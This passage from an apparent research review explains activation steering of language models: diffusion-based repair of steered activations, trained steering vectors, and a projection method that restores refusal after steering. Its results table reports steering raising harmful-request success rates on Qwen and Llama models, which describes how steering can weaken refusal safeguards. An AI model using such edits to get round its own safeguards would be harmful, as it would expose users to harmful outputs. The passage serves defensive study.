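Instead of limiting the edit, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, repair the activation afterwards. They trained a diffusion model on one billion activations from web text. Diffusion models, which are best known for generating images, learn to turn random noise into realistic examples. The repair works in three steps:

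1. Add the steering vector to the activation as usual.
2. Mix the result with an equal amount of random noise, which blurs unnatural details but leaves much of the intended change in place.
3. Run the diffusion model for 20 steps to remove the noise and produce a realistic activation.

Luo and colleagues tested the repair on sentiment, on directions from a sparse autoencoder and on three personas. At the same level of fluency, the repair made the output express the intended concept more strongly. This result is better evidence for the out-of-range explanation than a good curve fit, because the diffusion model was trained only to model natural activations and had no information about the steering target.

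In the published examples for the "evil" persona, the repaired text was more in character but still poorly written, with the same fluency score as the unrepaired text, 34 out of 100. The repair also changes activations that need no correction. Applying a similar procedure to unedited activations raised Llama 8B's prediction loss by 0.05.

The repair also takes a lot of computation. The diffusion model for Llama 8B has 3.4 billion parameters, and running it 20 times for each token takes roughly eight times as much computation as running the language model itself. Luo and colleagues tested the repair only on added vectors. It could follow any edit, including a closed-form one, though the repair itself is a trained, non-linear network.

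Gradient training can also improve the steering vector directly, although a trained vector is not closed-form. Xu and colleagues trained vectors to raise preference while preserving utility. On concepts from AxBench, one such vector for Gemma-2-9B scored 1.65 out of 2 on a combined measure of concept, instruction-following and fluency, compared with 1.06 for the difference of means.

### Protecting other safeguards

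A vector fitted for one trait can weaken a model's other safeguards, including its refusal of harmful requests. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, reduce this cost by removing one direction from the steering vector before use. If s is a direction of length one that interferes with refusal, the corrected vector is

v − (sᵀv)s

They then rescale the result to the original length of v.

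One closed-form choice for s is the difference between the mean activations on refused and answered prompts, but refusal depends on more than one direction. Li and Kasneci instead learn s by gradient descent. They train it to restore refusal of harmful requests, and require that the steered model's answers on the target trait change little and that refusals of harmless requests not increase.

They tested vectors for three traits: power-seeking, self-awareness and willingness to accept correction. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over all traits and attacks.

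| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the learned direction brought the rate below the unsteered model's rate for both Qwen models and close to it for Llama. The closed-form correction helped much less. Li and Kasneci report that their method largely preserved the vectors' intended effect and worked against types of attack not used in training.
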